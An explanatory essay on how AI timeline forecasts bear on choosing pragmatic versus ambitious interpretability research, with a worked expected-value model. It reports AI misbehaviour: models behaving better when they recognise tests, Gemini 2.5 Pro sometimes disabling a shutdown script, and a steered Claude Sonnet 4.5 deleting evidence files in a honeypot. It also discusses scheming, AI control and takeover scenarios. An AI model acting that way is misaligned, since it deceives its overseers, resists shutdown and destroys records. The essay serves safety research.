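# How AI timelines bear on the choice between ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

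## What are the two kinds of interpretability, and what is an AI timeline?

Interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour, often by examining its internal computations. Researchers who pursue ambitious interpretability want a complete or near-complete account of how a network computes what it does. Those who pursue pragmatic interpretability pick a specific safety problem, use the simplest method that solves it and accept partial understanding. Both camps support their approach by appealing to when very capable AI will arrive. If it will arrive soon, a pragmatic researcher can argue that there is time only for tools that work now. An ambitious researcher can reply that nobody should face such systems without first understanding how they work.

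### The tools

Engineers write the procedure that trains a neural network, but they do not write the computation the network learns. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) points out that in almost all cases they do not understand that computation either. In one of its examples, a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, used a Fourier transform instead of adding and carrying as a person would. Researchers worked this out only after the network had learned it.

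When a network processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Most interpretability tools read or change these numbers.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to detect a concept. To detect personal data, for instance, they would collect activations from texts with and without names and addresses, then train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. Probes take little compute to run, but Sharkey and colleagues caution that they detect correlations, so a probe may find information that the network carries but doesn't use.

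A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda and the Google DeepMind team, 2025) describes a case from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown 0% misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's alignment tests, largely because it had become good at recognising tests, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Anthropic's researchers derived a vector for this trait from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. Nanda and colleagues note that the vector might itself have contained something that induces bad behaviour, but they doubt that this explains the result.

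A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks a model's activations into many candidate concepts, only a few of which are active at once, and nobody has to name the concepts beforehand. In a project that the DeepMind team supervised, researchers studying made-up answers found SAE concepts that seemed to be active only when the model could recall facts about the person or thing in question. By steering with those concepts, they could make the model invent an answer where it would otherwise have responded that it didn't know, or respond that it didn't know the answer to an easy question.

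A circuit is a set of connected components inside a network that carries out an identifiable computation. In 2022, researchers found a well-known one that lets a small language model complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Even this simple task takes more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words, and the researchers' explanation omits the network's other main type of component.

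### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

That last complaint comes from Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI and wrote in a personal capacity. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) describes the goal as "to fully understand how neural networks work". He grants that nobody has a watertight definition of full understanding and that it may be impossible. He relies instead on tests that researchers can make steadily harder.

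To test an explanation of a single concept, researchers write down when the concept is active, predict its activations from that description alone, and put the predictions into the network in place of the real values. If the network performs as well as before, the explanation was good. To test an explanation of a circuit, they disable everything the explanation treats as irrelevant and check whether the behaviour survives. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest versions that Gao and his colleagues can devise, so for now the field uses weaker ones. His own team can explain behaviours about as complex as the 2022 example with half a dozen small components, checking the result by replacing everything outside the circuit with its average value. However, they trained these models from scratch to be simple inside, which, as Gao notes, makes the comparison with the older circuit less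 direct.

A commenter on Gao's post thought the definition would not hold. The commenter argued that no person can keep all the detail of a large AI system in mind, and that a guarantee about even one answer requires ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. If the ambitious camp settles for explanations that are only more robust than the alternatives, it is unclear why the work should not count as pragmatic. The commenter still liked most of the research and wanted it to continue.

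The pragmatic definition comes from Neel Nanda's mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which had earlier pursued full reverse-engineering. The team starts from a North Star, its term for a real intermediate goal on the way to AI going well. Researchers can rarely study that goal directly because the models that matter most do not exist yet, so they choose a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the future problem. In the evaluation-awareness case, the North Star is to stop models from behaving differently when tested, and the proxy task is to suppress that behaviour in a current model.

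The team then starts with the methods that take the least effort, whether or not they involve looking inside the network. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, Nanda's researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which of two instructions took priority. They rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown came first, and the model complied every time. They stopped there, without using probes or circuit analysis. The team acknowledges that much of what it now recommends falls outside mechanistic interpretability in the usual sense.

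Nanda and colleagues distinguish pragmatic interpretability from applied interpretability. In applied work, the present-day task is itself the objective, so a monitor built to catch misuse of a product succeeds if it catches misuse. In pragmatic work, success on the task is only evidence of progress toward the North Star. The team's criterion is whether a researcher who solved the proxy task would believe that the North Star was closer. A lie detector that catches a model only when it writes "I should lie now" would score very well on a benchmark made of such cases but fail on strategic deception, so a pragmatic researcher would have to throw out the benchmark. The same probe could belong to either kind of work, depending on what its builders want to learn from it.

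The two camps are closer than their labels suggest. Nanda and colleagues call ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several, and say they would welcome a complicated method from the ambitious camp if it verifiably worked. Gao wants measurable progress as much as they do, but they disagree about how to measure it. His tests measure how faithfully an explanation matches the network, while Nanda's team at DeepMind would judge every approach, including ambitious ones, by what it lets someone do.

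### What a timeline is

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated level of capability. For example, in August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, published a timeline for the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's model put the probability of an automated coder at about 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. His median date was therefore before 2030, but he still gave a 20% chance that the automated coder would arrive after January 2035 or never.

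A single year leaves out most of the probability distribution behind a timeline. *AI 2027* took its name from the year that its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought most likely. By publication his median had moved to 2028, and other members of the team had even later medians. A co-author, writing in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Having "short timelines" likewise means putting substantial probability on the date falling within about two to five years, the window that Nanda and colleagues use.

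Forecasters also predict dates for different events. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's November revision, forecasts two events beyond the automated coder. A superhuman AI researcher exists roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a panel of experts and of forecasters with strong track records, asks about artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of such forecasts, the panel's definition requires a system to outperform a top-10% expert on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. Nathan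 Benaich of the investment firm Air Street Capital predicted "AGI 2027" in his annual *State of AI Report* in October, and Lee complains that he gave no definition.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that OpenAI aims to have, by March 2028, an AI researcher able to advance both deep learning and alignment. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, gave his own odds alongside the AI Futures Project's in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026).

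| Source | Forecast made | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027, but not far under |
| Benaich, reported by Lee | 8 October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 |
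| OpenAI, reported by The Indian Express | Company target | AI researcher | By March 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, reported by Lee | 20 April to 11 May 2026 | AGI, as defined above | Median 2050 |

### Why the forecasts lie so far apart

The November entries rely heavily on an 11-week examination of research at Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

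Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a figure in November below 4%. They used several rough methods to estimate new dates for the superhuman AI researcher. A straight-line projection of research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas are worth testing, gives mid-to-late 2027. Extending the speed-ups that Anthropic's staff report gives mid-2028, and the group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. Lifland's own median had been about 2030. The forecasters published in a hurry and warned of possible errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusions.

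METR's number is uncertain. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders cannot check the rest because Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that publishing the details would give others a roadmap for going faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the work.

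In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam compares the forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and finds that the systems complete much shorter pieces of real work than the charts imply. He reports that the length of tasks AI could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. His evidence and METR's may both be sound, since METR's comes mostly from benchmarks at Anthropic and his from messy work elsewhere, but they point to different dates.

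Timing explains part of the 23-year gap to the Forecasting Research Institute panel's 2050 forecast. The panel answered in the spring, months before METR's report, using a demanding definition of AGI that included a cost limit. Its forecast also applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. But 23 years is a lot to attribute to definitions and a few months of news. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared various groups' forecasts with the past 18 months and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. This record is evidence against the slower forecasters on near-term progress, but it doesn't show who is right about the decades after.

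Companies' own statements are mostly about pace and don't give a date. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) quotes Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, in which the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy. The threshold is met when capabilities improve at twice the best rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Sergey Brin said in October that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. *2027*, a post on a personal blog, quotes the remark and adds that OpenAI has classified its Astra 6.2 model as having High capability for self-improvement.

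### From capability dates to a deadline

Interpretability researchers need a different date from any of these, the deadline by which a safety method must work because systems able to do great harm will exist from then on. Mowshowitz separates the arrival of a capability from three events that may come well after it: its effects on the physical world, the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and a visible takeover by AI.

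The deadline can fall before or after the date in the forecast. An automated coder may pose no great danger by itself, in which case the deadline falls later. Governments or companies might also slow development on purpose, which the AI Futures Project's forecasts exclude by assuming that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. On the other hand, Lifland and colleagues fear that a company will let a misaligned AI researcher build its own successors. A method for detecting the misalignment would have to work before that handover, and so before top-expert-dominating AI exists, with enough time left for developers to adopt it.

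Lead time is the time from starting a line of research to having a usable method. The chance that a method is ready in time is the probability that the deadline is further away than the lead time. Suppose, for illustration, that Halstead's August forecast for the automated coder were a forecast of the deadline. A method ready in January 2030 would then have a 40% chance of being in time, and one ready in January 2035 a 20% chance. If dangerous systems followed the automated coder by two years, a method ready in January 2032 would have a 40% chance. Halstead and his co-authors have since shortened their forecasts, which lowers all these chances.

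Few people give a date for the deadline itself. After METR's report, Lifland wrote that he was very worried humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. According to Mowshowitz, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz himself considers it realistic, although unlikely, that the point of no return will pass during 2027.

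## How do short timelines become a reason to build near-term tools?

An early deadline does not by itself favour any kind of research. Someone who shares Lifland's worry about the coming year might campaign for a slowdown, or might decide that understanding neural networks had become more urgent than ever. To get from an early date to a preference for partial tools, a pragmatic researcher has to accept four premises:

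1. The deadline may be only two to five years away.
2. Nobody will fully understand neural networks by then.
3. Partial tools can be ready by then, and they will help.
4. Effort counts for more in worlds where the deadline is early.

### Two statements of the argument

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind commits to something close to all four. The team wants its work "to pay off within ~10 years", and it puts extra value on work that becomes useful within two to five years because it considers early-AGI worlds "the most important possibilities to influence". A footnote adds a practical reason: if dangerous systems come soon, they will resemble today's models, so researchers can learn more from today's proxy tasks. The team describes near-complete reverse-engineering as "far out of reach" and credits the field's successes so far to useful but highly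 incomplete understanding.

Nanda and colleagues would still favor research with frequent feedback if AGI were 20 years away, because they think it makes faster progress per unit of effort. Short timelines are a separate reason for this approach, and they consider either reason enough to motivate some of it.

Marius Hobbhahn's *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025) makes a version of the argument that depends much more on dates. Hobbhahn, who works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, imagined an AI company telling him that it would build AGI by 2027 and follow his plan, but would accept no more than a three-month delay. His own median forecast for an AI replacing top researchers at AI companies was 2027. He thought that even people with later medians should give this scenario more than a 10% chance, which he considered enough to require a plan.

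With two to three years to work in, Hobbhahn assumed no major scientific breakthrough in interpretability and planned around improved versions of existing tools. His top priorities included security, better tests, monitoring of models' written reasoning and actions, and control, which means getting useful work out of a model safely while assuming it is scheming. Probes fit this plan because a company could run thousands of them in parallel at almost no extra cost, though he thought nobody had tried very hard to make them work. He gave fundamental interpretability research lower priority, calling a strategy of working out the fundamentals first "too risky of a bet". He still wanted some of it to continue, along with applied projects such as training an SAE on a company's best model and using it to build the best possible monitor for bad behaviour.

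Hobbhahn thinks partial tools could be enough because his minimum goal is for developers to know that the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research is not successfully scheming. They could then use that AI to do perhaps 100 years' worth of human safety research in less than a year, which might produce the deep understanding that people had no time to reach. The plan therefore depends on partial tools working at that moment, and Hobbhahn expects a bad outcome by default if they miss a scheming model.

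### A formula and a worked example

The argument becomes easier to check as a sum over possible deadlines T:

Value of a research direction = sum over T of p(T) × w(T) × q(T) × v(T)

Here p is the probability of that deadline, w is how much a given contribution counts in worlds with that deadline compared with others, q is the chance that the method is ready in time, and v is its benefit if it is ready. The four premises correspond roughly to a high p for early dates, a low q for ambitious work at those dates, a high q and a reasonable v for pragmatic work, and a high w.

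A project's expected value is a sum over possible timelines, so a project that would finish too late on some of them loses only the value it would have had there. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, applies this to writing a book. He estimates that such a project has a one-in-five chance of arriving too late, which leaves 80% of its expected value.

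Suppose that only two deadlines are possible, an early one with probability p and a late one with probability 1 − p. The numbers here are invented. Pragmatic work has a 0.6 chance of producing a usable method by either deadline. The method is worth 1 if the deadline is early but 0.3 if it is late, since by then models will have changed and other people will have built similar tools. Ambitious work cannot finish by the early deadline but has a 0.2 chance of finishing by the late one, and success is worth 5.

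| | If the deadline is early | If the deadline is late |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic work | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 |
| Ambitious work | 0 | 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 |

If all effort is weighted equally, pragmatic work is worth 0.6p + 0.18(1 − p) and ambitious work is worth 1 − p. Pragmatic work is worth more when 1.42p > 0.82, or when p is above about 58%.

If early-deadline effort counts double, the pragmatic advantage in early worlds rises from 0.6 to 1.2 and the threshold falls to about 41%. Without that doubling, if ambitious work also has a 5% chance of succeeding by the early deadline, it gains 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 in early worlds, and the pragmatic advantage there falls from 0.6 to 0.35.

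| Assumption | Pragmatic work wins when p exceeds |
|---|---|
| As in the example | 0.82 ÷ 1.42 = 58% |
| Early-deadline effort counts double | 0.82 ÷ 2.02 = 41% |
| Understanding has a 5% chance of arriving early | 0.82 ÷ 1.17 = 70% |
| Both of these changes | 0.82 ÷ 1.52 = 54% |
| Pragmatic tools keep their full value if the deadline is late | 0.40 ÷ 1.00 = 40% |

In the 5% row, the threshold moves by 12 points because the benefit of full understanding is so large. If ambitious work had a 12% chance of succeeding before an early deadline, it would match pragmatic work even in the early world (0.12 × 5 = 0.6), and no probability of an early deadline would favour pragmatic work. Premise 2 therefore needs to be close to certain if full understanding is worth several times as much as a partial tool.

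The last row concerns whether near-term tools remain useful. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* expects work aimed at short timelines to transfer fairly well to longer ones, and better than work aimed at long timelines would transfer to shorter ones. If that is right, it helps the pragmatic case about as much as doubling the weight on early worlds.

Using a real forecast in the example also requires deciding which dates count as early. Ord defines transformative AI partly by whether it could take over from humanity if misaligned, and treats its arrival as the deadline for alignment. According to *Broad Timelines*, Kokotajlo's forecast implied a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current US presidential term and 35% during the next. If "early" means before January 2029, p is 28% and ambitious work wins in every row of the table. If it means before January 2033, p is 63% and pragmatic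 work wins in every row except the one with the 70% threshold. But the later cutoff also gives ambitious researchers four more years, so their chance of being ready by the early deadline should rise too.

In an interview with Robert Wiblin (2026) recorded in July, Ord gave 2038 as his median for transformative AI and said he couldn't rule out its arriving within nine months.

### Does effort count for more if the deadline is early?

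Doubling the weight on scenarios where AI arrives early lowered the threshold by 17 points, so a pragmatic researcher who is unsure about the forecasts could still have the stronger case. Ord had already considered the timing of safety work in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. In a survey of experts at the time, the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040.

Ord compared planning far ahead to being nearsighted. People who work on a distant threat cannot see it clearly, so they may choose the wrong risk or the wrong approach, or do something that others would have done anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done decades early has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. When the threat is close, that loss of value mostly disappears, which is a reason to give direct work more weight in scenarios where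 advanced AI arrives early.

Ord also gave reasons to do some work early. The benefits of training, fundraising and recruitment grow over time, and some research consists of many stages that people must complete in order. He calls this second reason serial depth, and it could apply to ambitious interpretability if each discovery depends on earlier ones. He was less sure of serial depth than of his other points, and the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most.

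Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has made a more recent case for focusing on worlds where AI arrives early, which tlevin summarises in a post in the newsletter Multiplier. If AI takes longer, many more people will work on the problem, including world leaders, and existing projects will have had time to produce results. If it comes soon, people already working on the problem face less competition for useful things to do. They can also target their work better, because they probably know which companies will build the systems, which techniques those companies will use and which politicians will be in charge.

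The post quantifies this using Greenblatt's estimate of when the important decisions about AI will happen. That estimate puts 15% of their total importance before 2029 and 40% after 2036. The post triples the weight of the period before 2029, divides the weight of the period after 2036 by three, and leaves the years between unchanged. After rescaling, 44% of the total falls before 2029 and 13% after 2036. A weight of three would lower the threshold in the worked example to about 31% (0.82 ÷ 2.62). But tlevin adapted the multipliers from a survey that asked a somewhat different question and admits that they may be totally wrong.

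Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, argues that this kind of calculation leaves out how good the future would be if an AI takeover were prevented. Taylor and MacAskill accept that short timelines are more neglected and carry a higher risk of takeover, but preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is better. If an AI company fully automates its research by the end of 2027, takeoff would probably be fast, which would make it easier for a few people to seize power. If the same thing happens by the end of 2035, institutions will have had longer to prepare, and slower progress will give them more warning. By 2045, however, Taylor and MacAskill think authoritarian governments are more likely to lead.

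Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the value of the future, assuming no AI takeover, for all three dates. Taylor's figure for 2035 was 29% higher than her figure for 2027, and MacAskill's was 54% higher. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Taylor and MacAskill admit that they might have ranked the scenarios differently with a slightly different model or on a different day. Taylor's absolute estimates were also several times higher than MacAskill's. These estimates are weak grounds for a precise discount, but they suggest that the extra risk in early worlds shouldn't translate fully into extra weight. In the worked example, if higher risk doubles the weight on early worlds and a better late future divides it by 1.4, the threshold becomes about 49%.

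Researchers who estimate w also have to avoid counting the same factor twice. If a short deadline leaves too little time to finish a tool, q is already lower, so lowering w as well would count the deadline twice. The worked example already values pragmatic tools at only 0.3 in late worlds, partly because other people will have built similar ones. Doubling the weight on early worlds because few people are working on the problem would then count other people's work twice. This leaves w to cover mainly how much risk there is to remove and how good the future will be without that risk.

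Delaney's *What timelines to act on* argues that the overall level of risk can favor planning for either short or long timelines. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely may expect most of the risk to come from unusually fast scenarios and focus on those, while someone who thinks it is very likely may focus on slow scenarios because only those offer a realistic chance of preventing it. After weighing these and other arguments, Delaney finds the case for acting on shorter timelines somewhat stronger and tentatively suggests acting as though AI will arrive at the 30th percentile of one's forecast.

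How much weight to give short timelines also depends on who is doing the work. Forethought concludes that efforts to reduce takeover risk probably do the most good if AI arrives in two to ten years. People with enough background to start immediately should aim at the early part of that range, and funders at the later part, because a short deadline leaves too little time to spend large sums on hiring and training. An experienced interpretability researcher at an AI company belongs to the first group. A student who needs three years of training first has a much smaller chance of helping before an early deadline, even if both have the same forecast.

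### Why a field should do both

In the worked example, every unit of effort is worth as much as the last, so everyone should work on the better direction. Real research usually has diminishing returns, because people make the easiest discoveries first and then begin to duplicate each other's work. Ord makes a similar point about adding people in parallel in his essay for the Global Priorities Project. Nanda and colleagues see this within interpretability, writing that it is much easier to have a massive impact right now by studying reasoning models than by studying SAEs, which have already had a great deal of attention.

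The invented example can include diminishing returns. Suppose the chances of success, 0.6 and 0.2, apply if the whole field works on one approach, and each chance is proportional to the square root of the share of the field working on that approach. Quadrupling the number of people then doubles the chance of success. The split is best when moving a person from either approach to the other would gain nothing. If A is the value of putting everyone on pragmatic work and B the value of putting everyone on ambitious work, the best pragmatic share is A² ÷ (A² + B²).

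| Probability of an early deadline | Better single choice for everyone | Best share of the field in pragmatic work |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Ambitious | 16% |
| 50% | Ambitious | 38% |
| 70% | Pragmatic | 71% |
| 90% | Pragmatic | 97% |

At 70%, the mixed field produces a total value of 0.56, compared with 0.47 if everyone does pragmatic work. The split changes gradually with the forecast, while an all-or-nothing choice switches abruptly at 58%. Two people with quite different timelines could therefore recommend fairly similar splits.

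Combining the two approaches may also help because they can fail in different ways. Hobbhahn wanted AI companies to combine safety measures whose failures are uncorrelated, so that one catches what another misses. He did not know whether monitors that read a model's outputs and probes that read its activations fail on the same cases, and asked for experiments to test this. If they do fail on the same cases, a second partial tool adds less than its success rate suggests, and an entirely different line of research may help more.

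The square root is a guess, and it may be a poor one for ambitious work. If an explanation of a network is nearly useless for safety until it is almost complete, a small group working on it may achieve nothing, and the field would do better to staff the work fully or not pursue it. The case for a mix is stronger if incomplete understanding has some value, as the DeepMind team's experience suggests.

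### Advice to one researcher and advice to a whole field

Suppose that p is 50% and that only a tenth of the field currently does pragmatic work. The best pragmatic share in the table is 38%, so most of the field should still do ambitious work. But because so few people do pragmatic work, the next researcher would add about 2.3 times as much by joining them as by doing ambitious work. That researcher should choose pragmatic work, even though ambitious work would be better if everyone had to do the same thing. This advice would stop applying once the pragmatic share reached 38%.

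*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that "the marginal interpretability researcher" is more likely to have an impact by working on safety-relevant proxy tasks with modern models. Nanda and colleagues expect the field to do too much curiosity-driven basic science, because many researchers enjoy it most. They disagree about how much of it the field needs, but agree that some researchers should do it. Reading the post as a plan for all of interpretability makes it seem more extreme than intended.

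Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected to this reasoning in a comment on the post. He argued that nobody can identify in advance how the most important breakthroughs will help, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would work within ten years. His objection applies to the formula too. A researcher can at least guess q and v for a probe, but guesses about an undiscovered theory are nearly worthless, and people who rely on such guesses will tend to pick the option whose numbers they can defend. Ngo's examples are both successes, though, and his comment doesn't consider how many people followed their curiosity for decades and found nothing useful.

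Rohin Shah, whom the DeepMind team thanks for shaping its views, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. He thinks of the chance of success as an S-shaped curve, flat where a situation is nearly hopeless or nearly safe and steep in between. If AI safety is somewhere in the middle, many modest improvements should each help. Ngo thinks engineering-style work relies on getting lucky and can easily do harm, though he didn't claim that everyone will die without a deep theory of intelligence. They disagree mostly about v, the benefit of partial tools, and a different timeline forecast would not resolve that.

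Ord accepts that work on short timelines has advantages, because it is more concrete, more neglected and aimed at the period when society will be least prepared. But in the interview with Wiblin he rejected blanket advice to take on only projects that will be useful within a year or two. He would rather people specialised in different horizons and treated the community's work as a portfolio. Delaney likewise wants staff at AI companies to concentrate on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if both groups agree on how likely each timeline is.

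All of this requires some idea of what the field is already doing. Ord thinks people who work professionally on the AI transition are already hedging strongly against its coming early, and tlevin isn't sure that the AI safety field's current allocation is far from the one his weights imply. Both judgements are about AI safety as a whole. Within interpretability, Nanda and colleagues believe most researchers do not take a pragmatic approach, but they find it "pretty hard to tell" whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded.

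## Will tools built on today's models work on dangerous ones?

A tool that is ready in time is still useless if it works only on models that companies have since replaced. In the worked example above, pragmatic work had a 0.6 chance of producing a usable method by an early deadline, and that method counted at full value. Suppose instead that a tool that works today has only an even chance of working on the first dangerous system. The value of pragmatic work under an early deadline then falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and the probability of an early deadline above which pragmatic work wins rises from 58% to 73% (0.82 ÷ 1.12). The third of the four premises behind near-term tools, that they will help when the time comes, therefore depends on whether they keep working on newer models.

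### Will the first dangerous systems resemble today's?

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind thinks tools built on today's models will probably work on dangerous ones. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team expects the first truly dangerous systems to "look similar-ish to current LLMs" (large language models) if timelines are short. Finding that a method suppresses evaluation awareness in a current model would then be decent evidence about which methods will suppress it later. The team considers studying the current frontier a fairly robust strategy even if a new kind of AI replaces language models, because researchers who do so can adapt.

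The history of evaluation awareness gives this some support. Researchers had theorised for years about models that behave differently when tested, but apart from minor cases they didn't observe it before 2025. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the team's change of direction, Nanda said the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have been impossible a year earlier. As models improve, more of the feared behaviours turn up in systems that researchers can study. But new problems can also arrive quickly. Evaluation awareness went from theory to breaking a leading company's alignment tests in about a year, and some other behaviour could do the same shortly before the deadline.

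The team admits that its case weakens if transformative AI turns out to be wildly different from language models. Someone who thinks this is likely should be less excited about the team's work, and about nearly all other empirical safety research. The team doubts that foundational science would be much more robust, since it is hard to guess what will transfer and much of what interpretability researchers already do transfers badly. It suggests studying topics that have stayed relevant for years across different designs, such as superposition, where networks represent more concepts in their activations than they have room to keep separate.

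Whether dangerous models will resemble today's depends on how much research happens before they arrive, rather than how many years pass. If the 1.9-fold acceleration METR estimates at Anthropic held for two years, the company would make nearly four years' progress at the earlier rate. Companies can get a long way by training similar networks for longer, without changing their basic design. But in the scenario that worries Lifland, misaligned AIs that do research build their own successors, and there is no good reason to expect those successors to resemble today's models.

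The claim is most likely to hold for the first AI that can greatly speed up alignment research, the system Hobbhahn's plan needs to check. It becomes less likely to hold with each generation of AI that this system helps design.

### What the steering vector did to Claude Sonnet 4.5

The DeepMind team's leading example of a useful partial tool is Anthropic's attempt to suppress evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's report on the model's capabilities and safety tests, describes the attempt more fully and cautiously than the usual retelling does.

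Anthropic's researchers first used an SAE to compare the finished model with a snapshot from earlier in its training. Concepts they labelled "fake or suspicious content" and "fictional content and entities" had become more active when the model read alignment tests, while the changes were minimal on ordinary documents. Since the model also remarked more and more often that it was being tested, the researchers suspected that its good behaviour might partly depend on that belief.

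Their main test was a set of 100 invented scenarios, known as honeypots, that tempt a model working as an agent to misbehave. Sonnet 4.5 said it was being tested more than 80% of the time and misbehaved in none of them. The researchers then prepared 14 steering vectors. Ten were SAE concepts, and the other four were differences in activations between paired short prompts. One pair contrasted an assistant undergoing testing with an assistant having a conversation. They steered the model away from each of these four directions at every point in the text.

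All 14 vectors made the model mention testing significantly less. The most effective one also made it misbehave 8–9% of the time, while most of the others did so 1–5% of the time or not at all. In one scenario, the model played an assistant that had leaked a company's techniques to students, and it learned that a maintenance window would let it delete the evidence without leaving a log. Without steering, it refused. When the researchers steered it with the testing-versus-conversation vector, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. Its original refusal hadn't mentioned a test, which suggests that unexpressed awareness of being tested was also affecting its behaviour.

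Steering can disturb a model in ways unrelated to the intended concept. To check for this, the researchers steered the model just as strongly along ten random SAE concepts, and it never misbehaved. Steering strength alone is therefore unlikely to explain the misbehavior.

Even with the control, a vector for "this is a test" might also partly represent "behave ethically", so subtracting it could make the model less ethical as well as less suspicious that it is being tested. Anthropic couldn't definitively rule this out but thought it unlikely, because the prompt pairs don't refer to good or bad behaviour. Anthropic also said that steering might have degraded the model's reasoning. In the file-deletion case, the steered model didn't reason aloud about what it was doing, as models that misbehave without steering usually do.

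The roughly 8% figure is therefore a weak estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave if it believed a situation was real. It is the highest of 14 results, which biases it upwards. It also comes from one response to each of 100 prompts, so it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 15%. And nobody knew how the model would act in a real situation of this kind, so nobody could check the steered result.

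The experiment is good evidence that the original 0% was too low, but weaker evidence that Sonnet 4.5 was secretly dangerous. The older Claude Sonnet 4 had misbehaved in about 11% of the same honeypots without steering. In a second test, which tempted models to sabotage research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40% of the time, while steering raised Sonnet 4.5 only from zero to a few percent. In a third, about financial crimes, Sonnet 4.5 stayed at zero whatever the researchers subtracted. Under steering, it mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue harmful goals of its own.

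Nanda's team also concludes from this case that SAEs, despite the field's enormous effort on them, did not beat a vector from one pair of prompts. SAEs did better in Anthropic's separate tests, in which an automated auditor held long conversations with the model. Two vectors stood out there for increasing several kinds of bad behaviour at once, one from a prompt pair and the other from the SAE's "fake or suspicious content" feature.

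### The same method on later Claude models

Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios very similar to the honeypots, and it suspected that such material taught models to recognise tests. It removed those scenarios when it trained Opus 4.5. Early in training, Opus 4.5 mentioned testing less than Sonnet 4.5 had, but by the end it did so about as often.

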